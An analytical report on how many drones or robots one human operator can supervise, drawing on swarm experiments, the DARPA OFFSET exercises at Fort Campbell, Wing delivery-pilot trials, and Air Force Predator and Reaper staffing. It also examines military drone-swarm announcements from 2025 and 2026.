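A control method is scale-invariant if the same order works for a swarm of any size. Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues (2022), in *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*, claim this for a system in which a player draws areas on a touchscreen to attract or repel simulated drones. Each drone calculates its own path so that the group spends its time where the player has directed it. Swarms of 6, 12 and 24 drones all reproduced the same three drawings. In the game, players constantly capture each other's drones, and a player's last drawing continues to direct however many drones that player has left.

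This shows that the drones can carry out the same order at different swarm sizes. It doesn't measure the operator's effort, and 24 drones is a small swarm. The foraging experiment comes closer to a test, because people controlled 50 to 200 robots on two of the maps. The experimenters reduced each robot's range and collecting speed as the number rose, so every swarm had about the same total ability. The table gives the share of available points collected.

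| Robots | Selection | Beacons | Simple program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.0% | 39.2% | 35.9% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 35.5% | 30.4% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| 150 | 28.1% | 25.5% | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| 200 | 31.2% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 50.8% |

The programs did equally well at every swarm size, but people's scores fell significantly with both methods as the swarms grew. Their scores fell faster with beacons, which had been at least as good as selection at 50 robots. Since the programs were unaffected, the larger swarms were not inherently worse at the task, and people probably did worse because they found those swarms harder to instruct.

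People gave about the same number of orders to larger swarms, and each order affected more robots. By that measure their effort was constant, as the O(1) case predicts, but each order suited fewer of the robots that received it. With the selection method, the correlation between the number of orders and the score rose from 0.11 at 50 robots to 0.79 at 200. Only sixteen people used each method, so these correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that operators would have had to work harder to get the same results from a larger swarm. Hunt and colleagues' observers, who gave no orders, also reported changes in workload when the swarm's size changed slightly.

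The work caused by faults grows with the number of vehicles. Suppose the rescuer spends 15 minutes of each hour on orders to the whole swarm, whatever its size, and each drone needs two minutes of individual help every ten hours. She is then busy for 23 minutes of each hour with 40 drones and 35 minutes with 100. At 135 drones she is busy for 42 minutes, which is the 70% utilisation threshold. If each drone needed help only once in 100 hours, she would reach the threshold at 1,350 drones. A supplier who timed only the orders to the group would report the same effort for 40 drones as for 400, so a buyer should also ask how long operators spent on individual vehicles at each swarm size.

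## Testing one operator with a hundred vehicles

Simulated vehicles don't lose radio contact or crash in a gust. Outdoor demonstrations include the work that such failures cause, but people other than the operator usually do much of it, and announcements rarely give their number. In the best documented demonstration, one commander sent out 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, in a two-hour shift. Delivery pilots have since supervised up to 96 simulated aircraft at once, but operators at a NASA centre thought that even ten would demand too much of their attention.

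### Fort Campbell, November 2021

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) had two teams build swarms for soldiers fighting in towns. It held six field exercises at mock towns where the US military trains, the last at Fort Campbell from 3 to 19 November 2021. Adams and colleagues worked in the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and measured the workload of the team's two commanders. The researchers describe the results as the first known data on one person commanding a physical swarm in a real urban setting.

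The swarm consisted of small commercial drones and wheeled ground robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. On the main days of data collection, the team set out 81 to 93 physical vehicles and added 30 to 125 simulated ones, which received commands in the same way and looked almost the same on the commander's display.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in an upstairs room, out of sight of the swarm. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn and enlarge. A flat map would not have shown the walls of the buildings, where much of the information was. Vehicles doing the same job shared a colour, and the commander could handle them as one group. The commander could point a hand controller at a vehicle to see its battery level, equipment and current task.

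To give an order, the commander picked a tactic, such as surveying a building or exploring its interior, and a place to carry it out. The commander could choose individual vehicles or a labelled group, or leave the choice to a central program called the dispatcher, which picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment. The vehicles planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could swap with another.

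Before a mission, the team wrote a plan that arranged tactics in phases behind virtual buttons, then refined it in simulation. At 10:00 on 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the commander loaded a plan with eight tactics and launched a volley of vehicles within seconds. One commander said afterwards that the plans caused little workload, but that there was no real way to change them from inside the headset. When the swarm discovered something unexpected, the commander had to compose new tactics on the spot.

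Printed square codes called AprilTags stood in for enemies, civilians, explosives and pieces of intelligence. When a vehicle read a code, the software looked it up in a table and put the matching symbol on the commander's map. Some codes came with a radio beacon that could disable a vehicle, and some required several vehicles to approach together. DARPA used the codes so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarms larger.

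The codes also removed the rescuer's main job, judging doubtful pictures. Forty drones already sent as many pictures as she could judge, so a hundred sending at the same rate would send two and a half times as many. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might raise the commander's workload. In earlier exercises, the team found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the radio link could carry few of them.

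Both commanders had helped develop the system. They had been on the project since October 2017 and typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what two experts could do, and a newly trained soldier might find the system much harder to use.

The commander used 103 different vehicles on 16 November, counting both physical and simulated ones. The team set out 91 physical vehicles, and the commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles. Fewer than 103 were moving at any one time, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and many vehicles went out more than once. Two days later, the team set out its largest swarm, with 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, but two commanders shared it and used 110 of them.

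### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues write that the commanders' workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", yet they classify only 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates as overload. The two statements are compatible. The sensors and software described earlier produced an estimate every five seconds, and 377 of them showed overload. That is about 31 minutes in total, scattered over eight of the twelve shifts. (The exact share is 3.1%. The published figure comes from dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of by all of them.)

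The 3% is an average over very different conditions. It includes 38 minutes on 17 November when nothing had yet taken off, and several shifts with fewer than 35 vehicles. A single commander had 80 or more physical vehicles in only three of the twelve shifts, and overload made up 4.2% of the estimates from those three. Overload made up 16% of the estimates while the visitors were watching and fell to 4.7% after they left, although the swarm had grown by 30 simulated vehicles.

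The number of vehicles explains little of this variation. The shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5%, involved 26 simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room, where the team had gone to escape the rain. The longest unbroken overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles.

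In interviews, the commanders blamed having to pick vehicles one by one. One felt "red lined" when unable to rely on the dispatcher to choose. The dispatcher would assign real and simulated drones to the same job, and once the commander had to pick out only simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. An order that normally takes the same effort for any number of vehicles then takes effort for each one, as in the survey's O(n) case. The commanders also found it tiring to break off and answer colleagues who wanted information or had new instructions.

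The overload figures may be too high or too low, because the software used a fixed average for visual workload and could mistake stress for physical effort. When the longest overload on the visitors' day began, the software estimated physical workload at 62.8 out of 100, although the commander was mostly standing and moving their arms. Over all the shifts, the commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the software's estimates averaged 47.

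Even a perfect measure of workload would be little guide to how well the swarm did its job, since a commander might be comfortable while the swarm achieves very little. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but not how many codes the swarm found or how long it took to secure a target. Many vehicles were out of action before they had gone far into the town. A fair test would therefore compare the same mission with fifty vehicles and with a hundred.

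### When everything fails at once

The queueing models described earlier assume that each vehicle needs help independently of the others. Outdoors, a single cause can affect all of them at once. At Fort Campbell, the vehicles communicated over LTE, a type of mobile-phone network, and lost contact whenever buildings blocked their view of its base station. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher. One commander described "flying blind" while tasking vehicles whose reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

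Wind had a similar effect on 17 November, when gusts reached 28 miles per hour. Drones of the oldest model began falling from the sky almost as soon as the commander launched the mission plan. The display was not receiving their positions, so the commander could not recall them for several minutes, even though colleagues were asking for this.

Suppose a storm reaches the rescuer's valley while she has forty drones out. If she recalls them one at a time, at 10 seconds each, the last order goes out more than six minutes after the first. A single order to the whole group takes only a few seconds, provided the radio works. If it doesn't, the drones must already be programmed to respond to lost contact, for example by flying home or landing. In an emergency, the size of the fleet may therefore matter less than whether one order can reach every drone and what happens when none can.

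Some of these problems appear only at large scale. The other OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, first connected its vehicles through fixed Wi-Fi points, which left dead zones between concrete buildings. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), the team then bought radios that pass messages from vehicle to vehicle. After the change, the standard messaging software worked poorly with more than a few tens of vehicles, and the team had to replace it. A trial with ten vehicles would probably not have revealed this problem.

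### Five jobs around one swarm

The Northrop Grumman team reports that one user controlled 174 vehicles in November 2021, of which 84 flew and 90 drove. It also claims that its interface allows one operator to control more than 150. Over five large exercises, the team divided the work of running the swarm into five roles:

- The swarm commander sets objectives, turns them into a plan and revises it during the mission, but does not give orders to the swarm directly.
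- The swarm operator turns the plan into tactics for the vehicles and reports what they find.
- The swarm health engineer watches the network and the condition of each vehicle, and fixes faults remotely.
- The field operations officer manages launching, recovery, repairs and safety.
- Field support staff collect the vehicles and prepare them to go out again.

According to Taranta and colleagues, each role carries about as much responsibility as they found one person could handle without being overloaded, so by their account the operator could not also have planned the mission and looked after faulty vehicles. The ratio of 174 to 1 counts only the operator. Counting the commander and the health engineer as well lowers it to 58 vehicles per person, before including anyone in the field.

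They regard the field officer's role as partly a product of the exercises and expect to need fewer support staff as the technology matures. That may happen, but people and equipment on the ground were already a limit in 2021. DARPA wanted the system to handle 250 vehicles at once, but no official exercise reached that number. Taranta and colleagues attribute this to logistics rather than the technology.

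They also write that moving from one vehicle per soldier to more than 150 may increase effectiveness by several orders of magnitude. A factor of 150 is only about two orders of magnitude, and a swarm would gain that much only if each vehicle accomplished as much as it would alone, which the earlier foraging results make doubtful.

The Raytheon team arranged the work differently. Like the other team's operator, its "swarm commander" gave the vehicles their orders, and was the only person who did, but the missions could not have gone ahead without several other people. Adams and colleagues mention a team leader who gave the commander instructions, a colleague who set up the dispatcher and checked the network, and safety spotters in the field. Others changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived "disabled" drones. The experimenter also relayed messages.

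Two commanders shared the last shift, dividing the town into east and west, and they disagreed about how this affected the workload. One said it was lower because the other could be trusted to look after half of the area. The other found the work heavier because there was more talk in the room and it was hard to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. Only the first wore sensors, so the second's impression cannot be checked against measurements.

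### Ninety delivery drones and a formula

Julie Adams also led the trial with Wing's pilots, whose drones need almost no orders. In the first session, three of the six pilots had drones at 10 bases and an average of 27 in flight, while the other three had 24 bases and 31 in flight. In the second session, all six had 24 bases and an average of 76 drones in flight. Pilots tested in the first week had about 90 in flight and those tested in the second week had about 62, and Adams and colleagues could not find out why. Workload was much the same in both weeks, which slightly strengthens their finding.

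Each session alternated quiet periods with three events. One crewed aircraft came near, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad. The crewed aircraft needed watching but were not meant to require action. None of the events was a drone fault. The pilots had no contact with staff at the bases, although they do in their normal work. The pilots handled their displays and reference materials less often with the larger fleet, about 206 times per session compared with 263.

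The estimated workload averaged about 29 with either fleet. Fleet size appeared to affect workload only during the encounter with two crewed aircraft, when workload rose more with the larger fleet in the later minutes. This difference was statistically significant but very small.

Adams and colleagues had made a prediction with a modelling tool that normally adds the same amount of workload for each additional aircraft. They thought this was unrealistic for drones that fly themselves and replaced it with

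$$w = a(1 + r \ln n)$$

Here w is the predicted workload of monitoring n aircraft, a is the workload of monitoring one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate r sets how quickly workload grows. The logarithmic form comes from visual search, in which people scan larger sets of objects more efficiently, so each extra aircraft adds less work than the one before. The value of r was set at 0.5 based on the OFFSET exercises and a project for the Federal Aviation Administration.

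With 30 aircraft, the formula gives

$$w = a(1 + 0.5 \times 3.40) = 2.70a$$

and with 90 aircraft it gives

$$w = a(1 + 0.5 \times 4.50) = 3.25a$$

Tripling the fleet therefore raises the predicted workload by only 20%. Under the tool's usual method, monitoring 90 aircraft would be three times as much work as monitoring 30.

This formula produced the predictions of overload that the sensors did not confirm. Even for the quiet periods, the model predicted a workload of about 67 with the smaller fleet and 81 with the larger one, both above the overload threshold of 60. Those two figures imply that a is about 25. With that value the formula reaches 60 at sixteen aircraft, so a company that had used it to set a limit would have allowed each pilot sixteen drones.

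To fit the measurements, r would have to be about 0.01, which is close to no growth. Adams and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the limitations of the tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work. The choice of n may be another reason. The formula assumes that the pilot scans the drones, but these pilots spent most of their time looking at crewed aircraft, whose number does not depend on how many parcels Wing is delivering.

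The formula also has no term for the time the pilot spends helping drones. If each of 76 drones needs ten seconds of help every hour, the pilot is busy for about 13 minutes an hour. If each needs a full minute, the work comes to 76 minutes an hour, which is more than one pilot can do. The formula gives 3.17a in both cases. It therefore can't predict when an unreliable fleet will overload the pilot, though it can describe the effort of watching a reliable one.

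Adams and colleagues claim to have debunked the theory that pilots perform worse with more aircraft, which they trace to research on ground robots in the early 2010s. The trial does count against the theory if it means that the number of aircraft alone determines performance. But the fan-out equation of 2004 already made the limit depend on how long each vehicle can be left alone. It predicts a very large number for drones that hardly ever need their pilot, so Wing's pilots coping with 90 is about what one would expect.

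The weather events suggest that practice made a difference, and every pilot had practised before supervising the larger fleet. In the first session, four of the six pilots answered the first prediction question after the weather changed wrongly, and three were still wrong more than five minutes after the change. With the larger fleet, only one of the four answered the later question wrongly. If 90 aircraft make a pilot slower and an hour's practice makes the same pilot faster, the two effects could cancel out, so half of the pilots should have started with the larger fleet.

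These errors occurred with about 30 aircraft, so too many drones are unlikely to have caused them. They support the narrower claim that other factors matter more than the ratio of drones to pilots. They also weaken the trial's favourable finding on the pilots' awareness, because the weather was the only event that required action.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to affect pilots, such as the size of the area, how densely the drones fill it and how much the terrain differs across it. The test would be more informative if some drones also failed, because a pilot responsible for 90 aircraft would then have to find the one that needs attention.

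### Four aircraft at Langley

Aerospace America, a magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reports on tests at NASA's Langley Research Center that seem to suggest one operator can handle far fewer vehicles. Researchers from NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology studied people who supervise autonomous aircraft from the ground. The intended uses include air taxis. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the researchers' conference talk, concluded that "more than four aircraft would be problematic."

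The researchers wrote that going from four to ten vehicles "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends on what the operator has to do, and that their results may not apply to every kind of drone operation.

Their evidence also differs from Wing's. Five drones flew at the same time through departures, loops and arrivals at a mock vertiport, a landing site for air taxis, but each supervisor watched only one. The researchers studied several aircraft per person in simulations. For ten vehicles, they showed operators still pictures of a possible display, and the operators said that monitoring so many would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. Nobody in this part of the work handled ten moving aircraft, so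 the objection to ten rests on opinions about a display that did not yet exist in working form.

Opinions of that kind can mislead, because people shown a crowded display may fail to imagine a better one. In the study by Porat and colleagues, the health-monitoring operators couldn't imagine handling a sixth aircraft with their first display, but later handled about fifteen.

The difference between the two jobs explains much of the disagreement. The Langley supervisors followed individual aircraft through each stage of a flight. Wing's pilots watched the sky for reasons to pause the whole operation and left the individual flights to the software. The Langley operators said that to look after several aircraft they would have to leave routine work to automation and keep their attention for emergencies, which is close to what Wing has done. An air-taxi company would also have reason to accept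 fewer aircraft per operator than a parcel company, because a late response could harm passengers.

Neither four nor 76 is therefore a general limit for one person. A company with a new kind of aircraft would first need to list the decisions the supervisor must make and how often each one arises. If the supervisor has to approve 20 landings an hour and spends two minutes on each, that work takes two thirds of the supervisor's time, whether ten aircraft are landing or fifty.

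The Wing pilots' slow response to the weather suggests that the next tests should examine awareness more closely. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe an experiment in which people watch recordings of several aircraft while staying ready to take over. A memory task interrupts them at intervals, imitating the interruptions by colleagues with requests that the Fort Campbell commanders complained about. Questions about the situation come at random points, so they are harder to prepare for than the Wing pilots' questions, which came at fixed points.

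### Checking a claim that one person controlled N vehicles

Nearly all the questions about these trials fall into four groups, and the people who ran a demonstration should be able to answer them from their logs and staff lists.

1. Who else was working?
   - How many people launched, recovered, recharged and repaired the vehicles, looked after the network or stood by for safety? Dividing N by everyone whose absence would have stopped the test gives a ratio that a unit can plan with.
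   - Did anybody tell the operator what to do next, or interpret pictures for her?
   - Had the operator helped to build the system, and how many hours of training would a new operator need?

2. What did the team plan beforehand?
   - How many of the orders came from a prepared plan, and how many did the operator compose during the mission? A single click on a plan can launch seventy drones, but the time that people spent writing and testing the plan belongs to the cost of the mission.
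   - Did the vehicles have to recognise real people and objects, or markers from a known list?
   - Did the operator know which events to expect, and when?

3. What went wrong?
   - How many vehicles crashed, got stuck or lost contact, and did the operator notice before anyone else did?
   - Did any single fault affect the whole fleet? If so, how long did the operator need to regain control?
   - If nothing went wrong, how long was the test? Ten hours without a serious fault are still compatible with one such fault every three or four hours, by the usual 95% standard. A shorter test shows even less, unless the testers deliberately introduced faults.

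4. What did the testers measure?
   - Does N count the vehicles in the launch area, the different vehicles used during the shift, or those in motion at the same time? How many of them were simulated?
   - What was the highest workload and how long did it last? An average over a whole shift also includes the time when the network was down and nothing was flying.
   - Did the people who built the system also choose the measures and analyse the results?
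   - What did the mission achieve, and what did the same operator achieve with half as many vehicles? If the results are about the same, the other half added batteries to change and faults to deal with, and the smaller fleet is the better choice.

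## Staffing drone units in service

Unlike a demonstration team, which launches its vehicles once, a unit in service has to launch them day after day, often at night. Its planners use several ratios that are easy to confuse, including the number of people at the controls of one aircraft, the number of pilots a force must employ to keep someone at those controls at all times, and the operator-to-vehicle ratio, which most announcements quote. A large American drone can have two people at its controls, ten pilots assigned to its patrol and one aircraft per pilot, so "one pilot per drone" and "ten pilots per drone" may describe the same unit.

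### One patrol around the clock

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined how the Air Force staffs the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. The Air Force plans staffing by combat air patrol, which GAO's *Air Force* (2014) defines as keeping one aircraft in flight nearly continuously for 24 hours, including travel time. The Air Force planned on ten pilots per patrol. A 2008 study had recommended nine, but the Air Force kept ten, which it had earlier based on its commanders' experience.

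Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week can take ten pilots. If each pilot works five eight-hour shifts a week and spends six hours of each in the seat, with the rest going to briefings, handovers and breaks, that gives 30 hours. If leave, sickness and courses take up a fifth of the year, the average falls to 24 hours, and the patrol needs seven pilots (168/24) with no other duties. If each pilot also needs seven hours a week for training flights and office duties, the average falls to 17 hours and the patrol needs ten.

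These working hours are invented, but the number of hours each pilot must cover follows directly from the size of the team.

| Pilots per patrol | Weekly hours in the seat for each pilot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17 |
| 8.5 | 20 |
| 7 | 24 |
| 6 | 28 |

The Air Force's units mostly had between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol, and officials told GAO that the number had at times dropped to 6. Training suffered, and in fiscal year 2013 one unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions but only about 940 hours of training. Pilots also rotated through day, evening and night shifts, weekly in some squadrons and over several months in others. Most of the experiments that produced operator-to-vehicle ratios tested people for an hour or two, so those ratios may not hold for a unit that works nights.

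Distance adds more work. Suppose an aircraft can fly for 20 hours and needs four hours each way to travel to and from the area it watches. It can stay there for 12 hours, so two flights a day cover the area. Those flights total 40 hours, which means the unit has 1.7 aircraft in the air on average and needs about 17 pilots to keep one camera over one place.

At ten pilots per patrol, the Air Force would need 650 pilots for 65 patrols, but it calculated that it needed between 1,600 and 1,650, or about 25 per patrol, after adding commanders, headquarters staff and other positions. Even this was probably too low, because the 2008 study had left out the work of launching and recovering aircraft. Each patrol also took about four aircraft, three near the area of operations and one in the United States for training.

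Pilots are only part of the staff. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) describes a Reaper crew as a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras. A separate crew overseas handles take-off and landing, and the crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite link. Air Combat Command's fact sheet *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* lists about 55 people for round-the-clock operations with four deployed aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The RPA Boom* says it can take as many as 170 people to launch, fly and maintain one such aircraft and to process and distribute what it collects.

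If 170 people support one patrol, the operator-to-vehicle ratio makes little difference to the total. Having each pilot fly four patrols at once would cut the number of pilots per patrol from 10 to 2.5, which reduces the total by about 4%. Software that sorts the video might reduce staffing more than software that flies the aircraft.

### Four Predators for one pilot

The Air Force tried the 1:4 ratio in combat two decades ago. *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* (U.S. Air Force) reports tests over Nevada in September 2005, in which one pilot controlled two Predators for two days and four for the next two. The system, called Multi-Aircraft Control, reached operational capability in March 2006, when a crew flew the first mission with it over Iraq (Dumboski, 2006, *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*).

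The design assumed that the four aircraft would rarely be busy at the same time. The pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near targets that were not moving. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so a full team was five people for four aircraft, compared with eight for separate crews. That summer, the pilots were learning the system on real missions and had worked up from one or two aircraft to three. The squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Its director of operations valued the system partly because the squadron had a limited number of ground control stations, and each could now support more flights.

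Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, then the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, described another way to save staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that on many missions sensor operators could do simple jobs such as watching a site, and the pilot could take over if the mission called for an airstrike. At the time, the Air Force had one console that could handle four aircraft.

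The planners expected much more. In an Air Force briefing, Mathewson (2009) calculated that 50 patrols required 570 pilots under the existing system, of whom 70 did nothing but fly aircraft to and from their areas. With half of the patrols automated and the other half under Multi-Aircraft Control, the same 50 patrols would need 150 pilots. The 420 pilots saved came from three changes:

- Automating 25 patrols, each watched by one pilot position instead of ten, saved 225.
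- Multi-Aircraft Control on the other 25 saved 125, because it cut the pilots per patrol from ten to five.
- Automating the transit flights saved 70.

Multi-Aircraft Control therefore accounted for less than a third of the saving. It halved the number of pilots per patrol, but having each pilot fly four aircraft throughout would have cut it by three quarters. Mathewson listed the date for the version with 150 pilots as "TBD".

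That force never appeared. GAO's 2020 audit counted 1,320 pilots assigned to Predator and Reaper work in September 2019, against 1,652 authorised positions, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277 positions. These totals cover more than the pilots who fly patrols, so they are not directly comparable with Mathewson's 150, but they show no sign that automation had shrunk the workforce. A GAO photograph shows two people in front of more than ten screens, all needed to operate one aircraft. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on these aircraft, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people were still physically flying Predators and Reapers and that this could not continue.

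The most likely reason the service went back to one pilot per aircraft is that an aircraft needing little attention can come to need much more. Suppose each of four Predators needs a pilot's full attention for a tenth of the time, at unrelated moments. Two or more will then need it at once about 5% of the time, or an hour and a quarter each day. If each needs full attention for a fifth of the time, the overlap rises to 18%, or more than four hours a day. A ground battle that draws in several aircraft makes the overlaps longer, and they come when a late response does the most harm. A unit that keeps spare pilots for those hours saves far fewer pilots.

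The Air Force was also too short of people to train pilots to fly several aircraft at once. The number of patrols rose from 15 in 2007 to 65 in 2013, and the service took instructors out of its training unit to fly missions. General Larry Spencer, the vice chief of staff, said that 40% of instructors were also flying real missions and that the force had been flying 65 patrols with the resources for 55, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Learning to fly four aircraft at once takes more practice than flying one, and these pilots had hardly any time to practice.

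Both explanations are inferences from how the system worked and how short-staffed the force was, not official findings. They suggest that a commander who wants each pilot to supervise more aircraft should start with transit flights, where the pilot has the fewest decisions to make.

### Teams that share vehicles

A team of m operators for N vehicles can reduce the overlap problem because whoever is free can take the next call. For example, two pilots might share eight aircraft, each of which again needs full attention a tenth of the time.

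| Arrangement | Share of time when an aircraft has to wait |
|---|---|
| Two pilots with four aircraft each | 10% |
| Two pilots sharing all eight | 3.8% |
| Three pilots sharing all eight | 0.5% |

Sharing the aircraft cuts the waiting by more than half without adding staff, and a third pilot almost eliminates it. The third pilot makes the ratio of pilots to aircraft look worse, at 3:8 instead of 1:4, but may be why the other two can be given so many aircraft.

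The calculation assumes that a pilot can immediately take over any aircraft. But a pilot who has not been following an aircraft first has to find out what it is doing and who is waiting for its pictures. Two pilots may also answer the same call, or each may assume that the other has it. One of the two commanders at Fort Campbell had this kind of trouble near the boundary between their areas. A compromise is to give each pilot four aircraft and let the other take over a named one on request, so that exactly one person is always responsible for each aircraft.

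Every change of shift is a handover too. If a proper briefing takes ten minutes per aircraft and the unit works three shifts a day, briefings take half an hour a day at a pilot seat with one aircraft and two hours at a seat with four. Both the outgoing and incoming pilots are occupied throughout. Teams can stagger shifts by a few hours so that only one person changes at a time. The briefing should cover what the map does not show, such as an intermittent fault or a promise to a unit on the ground.

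The Air Force's split between launch crews overseas and mission crews in the United States adds two handovers to every flight but saves a lot of staff, because a small launch crew can serve aircraft that many mission crews fly. Only the launch crew has to live near the war. GAO notes that the Air Force can launch from another site if bad weather closes an airfield. A drone-delivery company could divide the work similarly, with local staff loading the drones and a remote centre supervising the flights.

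### Small drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian units fly much smaller aircraft for shorter periods, but their support staff outnumber operators too. Even a small drone can need six people. If five of them do something other than fly, a scout and two bombers flown separately take 18 people. Swarmer's software lets one operator run all three, which removes two pilots and leaves 16 people. The ratio of operators to drones improves from 1:1 to 1:3, but the unit shrinks by only a ninth. It would shrink much further if the three drones also shared one ground crew, which may matter more than sharing a pilot.

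Sine Engineering's Pasika system keeps drones circling until the operator orders them to strike, which shifts work to the launch crew. If each drone can fly for 30 minutes and takes five to reach its area, it can wait there for 25. Keeping ten in place would then require 24 launches an hour, even if no target appears. The crew might be busy almost constantly while the operator has little to do.

Ukraine's public claims about results since then are modest in scale. The doubling of one battalion's cargo deliveries is more useful than a count of drones because it measures work done, but the figure comes from the defence ministry itself, and the battalion may have had more drones or shorter routes in the second period. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reports that the head of Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology organisation, wrote that drone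 units were already moving beyond one operator per drone and hoped to turn to swarms during 2025.

In early 2026, Auterion, whose software guides drones in Ukraine every day, still expected its own swarm system to be first used in combat there within months, according to the Polish technology site CHIP. Other firms may have been ahead, but the forecast suggests that swarms were not yet routine at the front a year after Brave1's hopes for 2025.

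### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

Governments and manufacturers have announced several systems in which one person controls a group of uncrewed vehicles. No independent tests of these claims have been published, so the table lists who made each one.

| System | What one person controls | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Nemyx, in a US live-fire test, early 2026 | Three armed drones | The Pentagon and the software maker, Auterion |
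| Atlas, China, March 2026 | Up to 96 drones | Chinese state television |
| Separate Chinese claim | 200 drones per soldier | Chinese media |
| Swedish swarm, January 2025 | One or more swarms; ten drones in the video | Saab, which designed the software with Swedish agencies |

In the American test, one soldier supervised three small attack drones as they struck separate targets with live munitions. The soldier gave general orders instead of steering. Each drone ran a copy of Nemyx, and the drones divided the attack among themselves according to set priorities. A drone that lost contact with the soldier would keep trying to complete its task. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, said the test showed that the military trusted the system enough to put live warheads on it. The test supports that claim, but it gives little evidence of how many drones a soldier can supervise, since operators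 managed at least three in simulators twenty years ago.

CHIP calls the test probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. That is doubtful if the reports about Swarmer's scout and two bombers in Ukraine are right. CHIP doesn't report how many people armed and launched the three drones, or how many earlier attempts failed.

The figure of 96 for Atlas matches the number of drones its launchers hold. According to SlashGear, each launch vehicle carries 48 and two launchers work with one command vehicle. A support vehicle handles logistics and maintenance. If each of the four vehicles has a crew of three, the system has eight drones per person. Someone has to reload the launchers before the system can launch another 96. In the broadcast, the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and attacked it, but state television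 chose the targets and the footage.

The claim of 200 drones per soldier has even less support. Nobody can compare it with any of the experiments without knowing whether the soldier gave the whole group one order or judged the images from each of 200 cameras.

Saab's spokesperson told Defense News that one operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone, and that the drones in a swarm can carry different sensors and payloads. The demonstration video shows ten drones taking off and sending back pictures of snowy forest, which is much easier than finding people hiding in it. Saab said it developed the technology in a very short time, so Swedish troops had probably not had long to find its faults.

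A phone is also a sensible control station for an infantry soldier who must carry everything, though its screen can hardly show ten video feeds at once. The soldier would have to rely on the software to pick out what matters, and would need some way to learn that the software had missed something.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator

Military drones, boats and ground robots come from many makers, and each maker's vehicles often need their own control station and a person trained to use it. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme seeks software that lets one operator direct vehicles of different types and makers from a single interface.

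The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the programme as a prize challenge on 13 January 2026. DIU wanted operators to command vehicles by describing the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of working through menus. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, companies compete in increasingly complex rounds for awards that could total $100 million, and those that fail a round drop out. Evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and works with a range of vehicles. The best performers can go straight to contracts for large-scale fielding.

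The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, said on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the statement, reports that the department will publish the results when the challenge ends. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, who works in the office now responsible for unmanned systems, said the programme was building capabilities that reduce operator workload. The department gave neither a number of vehicles per operator nor a measurement of workload, so its statement is evidence only that the competition is under way.

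The competition has an advantage over most of the announcements above because it puts several companies' products through the same tests, which they can fail. The results will be most useful to a unit if they include how many vehicles each operator actually supervised, how many orders the software misread, and how many support staff each entry needed. If they only rank the winners, buyers will learn which interface was best but not whether any of them made a 1:10 ratio workable.

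A shared interface can hide differences between vehicles. A ground robot that loses contact can stop, while a boat drifts and a fixed-wing drone must keep flying. An operator who used to specialise in one type will have to know how all of them behave when something fails, or rely on the software for that information.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* also puts all the department's unmanned programmes under one office and acknowledges that the United States has been slow to field them at scale. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. It may help to settle who trains operators and how many people each unit gets, which the software competition does not decide.

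### What civil rules allow

The United States limits each remote pilot to one small aircraft in flight at a time, though a waiver raised the limit to four for the Las Vegas police. One pilot may therefore look after drones at several sites without a waiver as long as only one flies at a time.

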